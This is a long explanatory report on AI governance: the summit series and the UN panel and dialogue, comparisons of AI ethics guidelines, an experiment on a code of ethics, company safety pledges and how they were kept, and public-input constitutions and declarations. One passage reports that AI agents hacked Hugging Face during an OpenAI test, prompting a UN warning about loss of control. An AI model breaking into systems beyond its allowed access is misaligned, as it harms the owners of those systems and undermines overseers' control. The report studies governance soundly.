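Within days of the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both dropped "safety" from their names, which suited the politics of 2025 but did not necessarily mean that the work stopped. In March 2026 Brookings reported that the American centre was still convening the international network.

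The British government also announced at Bletchley that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science. An interim version was ready for Seoul, and the first full *International AI Safety Report*, with more than a hundred contributors, came out a week before the Paris summit. Bengio presented the second report in New Delhi. It covers AI agents as well as chatbots, and acknowledges that tests of dangerous abilities are still immature.

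According to Brookings, the 2026 report also discusses dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises specific safeguards if a model reaches a given level of ability. So scientists kept working on thresholds after the idea had disappeared from the governments' declarations. They can advise ministers on where a threshold could be set, but the decision to follow it belongs to governments and companies.

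### The United Nations track

A second series of meetings began at the United Nations. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which governments agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Paris signatories restated their support for both. At the Paris summit, Secretary-General António Guterres presented the United Nations as a forum where poorer countries could have a say, since a few companies and countries held most of the power over AI.

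The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, told the meeting that AI governance must put people at the centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Kratsios had complained in New Delhi five months earlier that the Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

On 21 September, the day before world leaders began speaking at the General Assembly, the panel published a brief on the danger of losing control of AI. That summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. Aguirre (2026) reports in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, that the panel responded to the hack by warning that current safeguards were "unravelling". According to Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, the panel thought there was a slight but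 real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm. The Bletchley governments had written something similar three years before, but they had no comparable incident to cite.

Also on 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. UNN's *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI* describes a mostly European group, presumably the same one, whose leaders wanted mandatory safety measures for advanced AI. The United States and China did not join. The declaration fits the pattern of smaller groups signing firmer texts and has the same weakness as the ministers' statement at Seoul. Mandatory measures agreed by 22 governments could affect foreign companies that sell in those countries, but would not directly control how laboratories in California or China train their models.

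In his address the next day, Guterres compared AI with nuclear weapons in the Cold War, when rivals set up ways to avoid misunderstandings and manage escalation. ITWeb's *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* reports that he asked the leading AI countries to share information about dangers and cooperate on testing. He also wanted "responsible pacing" of development and an international framework for managing risk, with independent oversight.

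President Donald Trump spoke less than an hour later and said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who fear that AI will kill everyone with those who had warned about climate change. He also announced that AI would from now on be called "super intelligence", a name he meant to cover all AI, including chatbots, rather than superintelligence in the usual sense. Borenstein notes that the leaders who followed him kept saying "artificial intelligence". Most of the speeches concerned the oversight of AI in general, so headlines about a debate on superintelligence can mislead.

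Other leaders wanted a share of the technology as well as limits on it. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Macron called for the capacity to audit AI models independently, but also said France intended to compete to develop them. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of companies of running "a race with no ethical boundaries". Lee Jae Myung of South Korea was more worried that the benefits would be spread unevenly. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said Britain would begin work on global standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

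On 23 September Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council at a meeting France had arranged.

### A lost purpose or a place for rivals to meet

Many who had welcomed the Bletchley summit thought the series went wrong in Paris. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement, and Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on bodies such as the UN panel. RUSI similarly reported that people who worked on AI safety had expected priorities to change but thought the host would still respect the process begun at Bletchley. The declarations support these critics if the summits' purpose was to get governments to act on severe risks, because the texts moved away from that purpose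 after May 2024.

The other view is that the meetings keep rivals talking until they are ready to agree on more. The New Delhi list includes the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran. Few of these governments would have signed a demanding text, and a forum limited to governments that accept restraint can't restrain the others. Bletchley is also evidence that the United States and China can both accept strong language about AI when it suits them.

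Talking doesn't always lead to agreement, though. The long talks on autonomous weapons had not produced a mandate to negotiate by November 2026. The United States and China both signed in New Delhi, but neither joined the 22-country declaration seven months later.

Timing is another problem for the hopeful view. A forum that meets for a few days every year or so, with a new host each time, is badly placed to respond to an emergency. The gaps between summits have grown from about six months to nine, then twelve, and the next will be sixteen. When the Hugging Face incident alarmed governments in the summer of 2026, the next summit was about a year away, so leaders took the matter to the UN.

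Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, alongside an annual UN conference on useful applications of AI. Rösti said the aim was to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The agenda's two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that the summit should cost about 6 million Swiss francs and that the government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the work. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

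The thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul would fit under Geneva's second priority. If the United States and China both signed a text that revived those thresholds, governments would look more patient than aimless for having spent years on vaguer declarations.

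## Company pledges and whether written principles change conduct

By April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its Recommendation, at least 84 documents set out ethical principles for AI. Private companies had written 19 of them and government agencies 18. The rest came from universities, professional societies, charities, a federation of trade unions and a political party. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared all 84 to find out whether the world was coming to agree on what ethical AI means.

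### What the lists share

No library catalogues such documents, so Jobin and colleagues searched web pages that listed them, went through hundreds of Google results and followed citations until nothing new turned up. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, which produced 3,457 tags, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted these under eleven headings.

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Some of the things it meant |
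|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Publishing source code; admitting a system's limits; explaining decisions in plain words |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Preventing bias; respecting diversity; letting people appeal |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | Preventing injury, discrimination or loss of skills |
| Responsibility | 60 | Settling legal liability; acting with integrity; reporting wrongdoing |
| Privacy | 47 | Protecting data; keeping it secure |
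| Doing good | 41 | Benefiting customers, humanity or "all sentient creatures" |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Free expression; freedom from surveillance; a choice of platforms |
| Trust | 28 | Earning customers' trust; in one document, not trusting AI too much |
| Sustainability | 14 | Using less energy; protecting wildlife |
| Dignity | 13 | Telling people when they are dealing with a machine |
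| Solidarity | 6 | A safety net for people who lose their jobs |

"The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines", a 2019 review of 84 documents, found five principles that each appeared in more than half of them, but none that appeared in all. In 2020 Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 prominent documents and grouped 47 principles into eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency, fairness, human control, professional responsibility and human values. Fairness came up in every document, and human control in about two thirds.

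The two teams probably disagree about fairness because they chose different documents. Fjeld's team picked well-known general lists, while the 84 documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed include texts on narrow subjects such as radiology and self-driving cars. Sorting principles under headings also involves judgement. Jobin and colleagues put "non-subversion", also the name of the Asilomar principle on respecting civic processes, under avoiding harm, but another team might have put it under freedom.

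The documents agree more on headings, such as transparency, than on what those headings require. If a bank promised to be transparent about the software it uses to decide on loans, some documents would have it publish the source code, and others would have it give rejected applicants an explanation without jargon. Data protection offices and nonprofits mostly wanted audits, whereas companies mostly proposed technical fixes. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents also differed on why a principle mattered and whom it applied to.

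Some of the demands conflict. A developer may need more data about minorities to make a system less biased, but those people may want to keep their data private. The documents left unclear which principle should take priority. Dan Weld had made a similar complaint about the Asilomar list, one of the 84 documents.

The sample also overstates how much of the world took part. American and British organisations issued 40% of the documents, and no African or South American country issued one of its own. The researchers could include only texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. The 84 lists are not independent opinions, because drafters read one another's work, as the Asilomar organisers did.

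### The comparison with medicine

AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, which tell doctors to respect patients' choices, avoid harm, do good and be fair. Doctors have made some use of theirs, but Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that the resemblance is not encouraging, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has: a common aim, a long professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and accountability when someone breaks them.

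A surgeon and a patient both want the patient to get better, and the surgeon has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. When a programmer writes software that ranks job applicants, the customer is the employer, and the programmer's company owes its main fiduciary duty to its shareholders. Nobody has to put the applicant first. Hospitals have budgets and drug companies seek profits, but Mittelstadt argued that strict regulation stops them from putting either ahead of patients.

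The surgeon also inherits centuries of argument about what a good doctor does, much of which followed disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the American rules of the 1970s were a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Programmers, by contrast, come from many disciplines, lack a shared profession, and may never learn whom their software harmed. Patrick Lin had noticed the same lack of a shared profession at Asilomar.

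A surgeon with good intentions still needs to know what "respect the patient's choices" requires in practice. Ethics committees and hospital policies have turned the phrase into procedures, including rules on consent. There is no similarly agreed way to apply "fairness" to hiring software. It might mean that men and women get interviews at equal rates, or that equally qualified men and women do, and these can require different software. Mittelstadt thought that vague words hid such disagreements until somebody had to build a system.

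A negligent surgeon can be held liable in court and lose their licence, but a programmer expelled from a professional society can keep working.

Mittelstadt proposed remedies including licences for developers of high-risk systems, independent audits, and attention to the conduct of companies as well as individual programmers. He also warned that signing a code requires nothing of a company and gives politicians a reason not to regulate.

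Some of this is out of date, because the EU's AI Act will give makers of certain recruitment systems legal duties, though these don't apply yet. Mittelstadt had accepted that the principles could count as a success if they led to a framework that put the vital interests of users and the people affected first. The Act took its definition of AI from the OECD text, but it doesn't make programming a profession like medicine.

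Elizabeth Seger, who studies AI governance, defended AI principles in 2022. She agreed that they are hard to turn into rules and that companies use them to look good, but thought critics had overlooked that they can also change what a profession regards as normal. Doctors once assumed that "doctor knows best". Respect for patients' autonomy began as only a broad principle but changed how doctors understood their job.

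Seger's strongest argument is that people follow rules more carefully when they believe in the principles behind them. The law may require a patient's consent before an operation. A doctor who believes in patients' autonomy will check that the patient understands the alternatives, while one who doesn't may just get a signature. Programmers who think a safety checklist is pointless will likewise fill it in as quickly as they can. She therefore wanted both principles and binding rules, and said that posting a list on the wall wouldn't be enough.

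Most of her evidence comes from medicine, where the principles arrived alongside research laws, ethics committees and licensing boards, so it's hard to tell how much the principles would have achieved by themselves. Mittelstadt could accept nearly everything she wrote, since his complaint was about principles without such laws and institutions.

### An experiment on a code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested one code directly in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The ACM, a large professional society for computing, intends its code as a basis for ethical decisions.

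The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students, who got extra course credit, and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. They asked each participant to imagine starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

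Everyone then considered eleven situations, most adapted from an online forum where programmers discuss their work, and chose one of two actions or "unsure". In one situation, they could copy code to a personal hard drive to carry on working at home, or stay late at the office. Among students who had seen the code of ethics, 27 out of 29 chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who hadn't seen it.

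The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any of the eleven situations, among either students or professionals. They also found none when they limited the students in the code group to those who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the company's page.

The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. On another question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code picked the first option, compared with 50% of those who didn't. When researchers test many questions, some gaps that size will appear by chance, and after correcting for this, McNamara and colleagues did not count it as significant. The same gap might be significant in a larger study.

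The comparison group had read that the company valued strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. It also measured what people said they would do, without pressure from a manager or a deadline. People usually describe themselves as better than they are, which leaves less room for a code to improve their answers.

An unplanned finding may be more useful. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less whenever they detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write such software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers suggested that developers might learn more from notorious cases than from codes of ethics. But they didn't randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may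 differ in other ways.

Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, but others found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of research on professional behaviour which found that having a code made no discernible difference by itself, but that codes helped when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. That fits the experiment with the fictional company, which had no means of enforcement. It also fits Seger's view, since a few minutes' reading is unlikely to change a culture.

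### What companies promised the White House

A company's pledge can be easier to test than a code, because outsiders can check whether the company did what it said. Seven AI companies made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023, another eight companies joined in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Companies were to follow these voluntary commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

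The first version applied to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. Read literally, it required little of a company whose models stayed behind its rivals'. The September version applied instead to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each quoting the original text. They gave each company one point or none on each indicator, based on evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters and settled the rest with their colleagues.

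| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made images and sound so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy | 55% |
| Share information about dangers with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them, known as red-teaming | 35% |
| Apply AI to problems such as cancer, and help the public understand it | 35% |
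| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 23% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple got four points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score was 53%. The original seven companies averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%.

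Security of model weights was the weakest area. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards, so this commitment is among the most important if a model is dangerous. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The figures differ because the text lists Palantir, a data analysis company, among eleven companies with no points, while the table of scores gives it full marks.

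The highest average score, for marking images and sound made by AI, overstates the companies' performance because half of them made no models that produced such material and got the points anyway. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Many of them were already following an industry standard.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is unsurprising because it also advertises their products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the American AI Safety Institute test their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

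### What a public record can and cannot show

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well but not disclose how, because the details could help attackers, so the low score for security may partly reflect sensible secrecy.

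But secrecy can't explain all of it. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed something similar without much risk. Secrecy also can't explain the poor score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where eight companies got zero, since such a reward only works if outsiders know about it.

The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The commitment said only that companies would work on "protecting children", and the researchers gave credit for any reasonable step. They questioned whether commitments this broad mean much.

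Companies rated themselves even more generously. Meta said it had shared information by publishing details of its models, but the researchers wanted evidence that it had shared more than what was public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws but didn't specify that they covered its AI. Anthropic published a page matching each of its commitments to something it had done. The page shows readers which claims to check, but it doesn't prove that the company kept its commitments.

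Even a perfect score would not show that the White House had changed any company's conduct, because the study has no record of what each company was doing before it signed. The early signatories may have scored well because they already did most of what they promised, which is the explanation the researchers lean towards. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and companies that join such a body are probably more interested in safety to begin with.

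The researchers wanted future commitments to specify what would count as fulfilling them, to suit the company making them, and to require a progress report after, for example, six months. The 2023 commitments were the same for every company, so even companies that hardly develop models promised to protect model weights.

### The Seoul deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, came closer to this advice. The signatories included Chinese, Korean, Emirati and French companies as well as American ones. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, explaining how it would measure and limit severe risks.

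According to the law firm Freshfields, the framework had to set thresholds at which the company considered a risk intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If the company couldn't stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. So in 2024 the companies accepted for themselves the kind of thresholds that ministers at the same summit only planned to work on.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that Yoshua Bengio was pleased with the promise to halt dangerous models but thought it would need to be backed by formal regulation. Each company would choose its own thresholds and judge whether it had reached them.

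More companies joined later. The British government added names just before the Paris summit, according to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* puts the total at 20.

In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published frameworks from ten of the original 16, counting one from Elon Musk's xAI that was still a draft. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu were missing.

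Several of the ten companies published their frameworks within days of the summit that served as the deadline, which is some of the better evidence that a written pledge changed what companies did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks or drafts before the Seoul summit, so the pledge doesn't explain those. But it is unlikely that several others independently chose to publish in the same week, so the deadline seems to have affected at least the timing.

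### The 2026 Safety Index

The most recent broad assessment is the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, which covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, using public documents and survey answers collected by the institute. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

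Seven of the nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, including Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. About 16 months after the deadline, five had published frameworks, Z.ai still had none, and the reviewers told Mistral to publish one.

Publishing a framework proved easier than keeping the rest of the promise. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach a danger threshold. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Freshfields mentions no such exception in its summary of the Seoul promise.

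A reasonable argument for the change is that a promise to slow down only if the others do is easier to keep, since slowing down alone gave the worst score in the two-laboratory example. But if every company makes that promise, a single company that races releases all the others from theirs, and the Seoul commitments set up no way of checking compliance.

The reviewers found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. At OpenAI, company leaders can overrule the group that advises on safety. At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, so the thresholds have little practical effect.

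Companies also weakened an older set of rules that had been clearly worded. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026 all four gradually moved away from these bans and sought defence work, though the Index notes that Anthropic keeps limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The institute that publishes the Index also campaigns for limits on AI. It organised the call for a ban on superintelligence, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, as its page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* records. Low grades for voluntary safety work help its case. The seven reviewers are independent of the companies and work in several countries, but some are outspoken critics of the industry. One of them, David Krueger, called companies' lack of progress towards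 credible safety plans "scandalous". The institute lets reviewers decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far they disagreed.

For these reasons, the factual findings deserve more confidence than the letter grades. Anyone can look for a framework on Z.ai's website or compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy, but whether the result merits a C+ or a B is a matter of opinion. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the Index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. That is a fair reading, but the article reports the Index's findings without independently confirming them.

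Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take the top three places in both the Index and the study of the White House commitments. But openness raises a company's score in both. Ten of the Index's 37 indicators concern information sharing, and the earlier study counted only published evidence, so a careful company that published little would do badly in both.

### Which promises companies keep

The table compares four promises from the two sets. None came with an official inspector or a penalty.

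| Promise | Specific act? | Deadline? | Can outsiders see it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | Yes | No | Yes | All 16 companies did |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats to model weights | Mostly | No | Hardly | At most two of 16 showed that they had one |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | February 2025 | Yes | Ten of the original 16 had by early 2025 |
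| Stop if a risk can't be kept below a threshold | Only once the company sets the threshold | No | Hardly | Four leading companies weakened their pledges to pause |

Companies were better at keeping pledges when the promised act was specific and visible to outsiders, and a deadline seems to have helped. But these pledges were also cheaper to keep. A few people can write a framework in some months, whereas abandoning a finished model could cost billions. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of clear wording from that of low cost, and the reversal on military work suggests that clear wording isn't enough when enough money is at stake.

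Public evidence is limited because companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. An outside reviewer can examine the secret material and publish a conclusion, as METR did at Anthropic. Someone scoring only published documents could not have discovered that the company's public report understated the acceleration. Amodei has promised to admit resident evaluators, which would make such checks routine at this one company.

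There is little direct evidence on the effect of penalties, because the voluntary pledges had none. The closest evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute, which reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines for binding American and European rules approached. This is roughly what one would expect from the research on workplace codes, and it resembles the situation in 1976, when biologists who broke the safety rules risked losing their grants.

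Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. That is far more than it costs to write a framework, but it could be much less than the company expects to earn by releasing a model before its rivals.

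## Principles written with the public and by political coalitions

Officials, executives and invited experts wrote almost all the texts described so far, and the public could at most sign them. In November 2017, a group at the Université de Montréal instead published a draft declaration on the responsible development of AI and asked the public to help revise it. The final version, the Montreal Declaration, came out in December 2018.

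### Workshops in Quebec's libraries

More than 500 people took part, most of them in 15 workshops. The organisers, led by the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac, held some workshops in public libraries, where anyone could come. Others were full-day meetings that also included specialists and people from the professions concerned. The participants were volunteers, so they were probably more interested in AI and had more free time than the average Quebecer.

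Each table discussed a short story set in 2025 about AI in a school, a hospital, a workplace, a city or the justice system. Participants talked about what could go wrong in the story, then what people should do in the next few years to prevent it. This format suits non-specialists, because a parent with no opinion on "algorithmic transparency" may still have plenty to say about software that alerts teachers to pupils who are likely to drop out.

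The draft had seven principles: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The final version has ten. It dropped knowledge as a separate heading, changed justice to equity, and added solidarity, the inclusion of diversity, prudence and sustainable development. It also has detailed rules under each heading. One is that only human beings may decide to kill, which is much clearer than the Asilomar principle that an arms race "should be avoided".

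Academics wrote the final text, and both specialists and the public had commented on the draft, so it is hard to know which group's comments led to a new heading. But anyone can compare the draft with the final version and see that the text changed.

### A chatbot constitution from 1,000 Americans

Developers can ignore a declaration, but a rule used to train an AI model affects how the model behaves. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. The model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles. A model then uses the principles to choose the better of two answers, and those choices guide further training.

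In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a list of principles for AI. The sample roughly matched the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements, lets them agree, disagree or pass, and lets them add statements of their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis also sorted them by how they voted into two groups, which had different opinions but agreed on most statements.

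The researchers supplied some example statements, removed submissions that were hateful, irrelevant or repetitive, and kept only those that both groups broadly supported. They then merged similar ideas and reworded them as instructions for comparing two answers. As at Asilomar, requiring a high level of agreement excluded divisive ideas.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on balanced, objective answers and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and people who tried them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in a test covering nine kinds of social stereotype.

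The public's rules had a measurable effect and no obvious drawback. But Anthropic treated the exercise as research, kept the final decision on which rules to use, and did not adopt the whole list. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the model's constitution.

### OpenAI asks people to rank answers

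OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long document describing how its models should behave. In August 2025 it reported the views of more than 1,000 people in 19 countries on the kinds of behaviour the document covers. Participants read prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each from best to worst, and explained their choices, but OpenAI didn't ask them to write rules.

OpenAI then used one of its own models to rank the same answers according to the Spec. The participants' rankings mostly agreed with these. Where they differed, OpenAI looked for a change to the Spec's wording that would bring them closer. It adopted some of the proposed changes, put off others and rejected the rest. For example, participants were more willing than OpenAI to let a model write political messages tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI kept its restriction.

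The two companies' methods have opposite weaknesses. People who vote for a rule such as "be impartial" may dislike the answers it produces. Ranking real answers avoids this, but someone then has to infer a rule from the rankings, and OpenAI did this with its own software. Both companies also chose the subject. Participants could influence how a chatbot talks about abortion, but neither company asked them whether it should train a more powerful one.

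### From a six-month pause to an open-ended ban

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories didn't act quickly. The letter argued that decisions about whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

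More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. One was Elon Musk, who started xAI the same year. No leading laboratory announced a pause. That April, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter, so the letter probably wasn't the reason. As in the two-laboratory example, any company that stopped alone would have fallen behind, and the institute could not inspect or penalise laboratories.

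The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus on its safety. It does not call for limits on current AI. The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, former Irish president Mary Robinson and five Nobel laureates.

The 2025 statement also changed the default. The 2023 letter would have let work resume after six months unless somebody extended the pause, whereas the 2025 statement would keep its ban until both conditions are met. A sizeable minority of scientists could therefore keep the ban in place by remaining unconvinced. Supporters would say this default suits something that might be irreversible. The condition about the public is harder to apply because the statement doesn't specify which country's public it means or how much support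 counts as strong.

### Ninety guests in New Orleans

In January 2026 the institute gathered a very different group from the one it had taken to Asilomar. About 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, not knowing who else was coming until they walked in, according to a Verge report that opens the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The report puts the meeting in early January, but the institute's own copy of the text gives 26 to 28 January.

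The organisers deliberately left out the AI industry. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears* reports that Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures programme, said companies had dominated earlier discussions. Leaving them out addressed one of the main complaints about Asilomar in 2017. Meredith Whittaker, one of the six critics Blue and Hogan had noted were absent from Asilomar, signed the new text.

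The participants discussed whether AI would concentrate wealth and power, and how it would affect human dignity, freedom and privacy. Richardson, who took part as a member of the G20 Interfaith Forum, a religious network, describes these sessions in *Keep the Future Human*. In one session, people compared the big online platforms to feudal manor houses, which keep most of the value and leave their tenants the minimum. In another, they adopted the core principle that technology is not inevitable, and wanted unions and community organisations to counterbalance AI companies.

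It is less clear who wrote the declaration. In the institute's 4 March announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, Hardin (2026) wrote that the coalition had drafted it in several in-person workshops, gathered in New Orleans to ratify it and finalised it afterwards. Richardson recalls that Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, opened the meeting by setting the goal of producing a declaration by its end, and that somebody introduced the text on the last day. The institute wrote the preamble itself. Neither account gives a vote count or an agreement threshold like the 90% rule at Asilomar.

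The conference website lists about 100 people, including a dozen who worked for the institute and half a dozen from an events company. Attending did not commit an organisation to anything. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union both had staff there, but neither is listed as endorsing the declaration.

### Thirty-three principles

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles under five themes: seven on keeping humans in charge, six on avoiding concentration of power, seven on protecting the human experience, six on human agency and liberty, and seven on the responsibility of AI companies. Dawn reported 34, probably because the version on the institute's conference website prints the principle on honesty about what AI can do under two themes.

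Some of the wording comes from the Asilomar principles. Both texts include the principles that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" and that it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm. This is clear evidence that the 2017 list influenced a later one, though the same institute published both. Elsewhere the new text is much tougher, as the table shows.

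| Subject | Asilomar principles, 2017 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that improves itself | Allowed under strict control | Nobody should design AI that can improve itself autonomously |
| Superintelligence | Only for widely shared ideals and everyone's benefit | Prohibited until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| When AI does harm | People can find out why | People can also find out who is responsible |
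| Developers' responsibility | To shape the moral consequences of AI | Legal liability, and criminal penalties for some executives |
| Personal data | People can see, manage and control it | People can also have it deleted from training data |

Fifteen of the 33 principles use the word "must", compared with three of the 23 in 2017. Several could go into a bill almost unchanged. Under these, no AI system may have legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property or go to court. AI-made content that people could reasonably mistake for human work must be clearly labeled. Executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children, or for systems that cause catastrophic harm, should face criminal penalties. Dawn described this last demand as covering "serious harm", but the text sets a higher threshold.

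Other principles are as loosely worded as any from Asilomar. A company could hardly break the principle that AI development should prioritise "creating authentic value", since every company thinks its products are valuable.

Like the 2017 list, the declaration has no principle that mentions discrimination or bias. American conservatives and progressives disagree about that subject more than about most others, which may be why it's missing. The technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, partly addressed the omission in a supplementary statement. It supported the "spirit" of the principles but wanted work to be central to any AI policy, warned about discriminatory outcomes, and asked for stronger bargaining rights. It also cautioned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable.

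### An unusual list of supporters

The declaration's endorsers include Steve Bannon, who was Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The president of the National Association of Evangelicals also signed, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the economist Daron Acemoğlu. The organisations that signed include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. By December 2026 the website showed 908 individual and 313 organisational signatures.

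The number of organisations is less impressive than it looks, because many are tiny businesses, more than a dozen names appear twice, and one entry is "Self". The teachers' union matters far more to a politician than most of the other entries combined.

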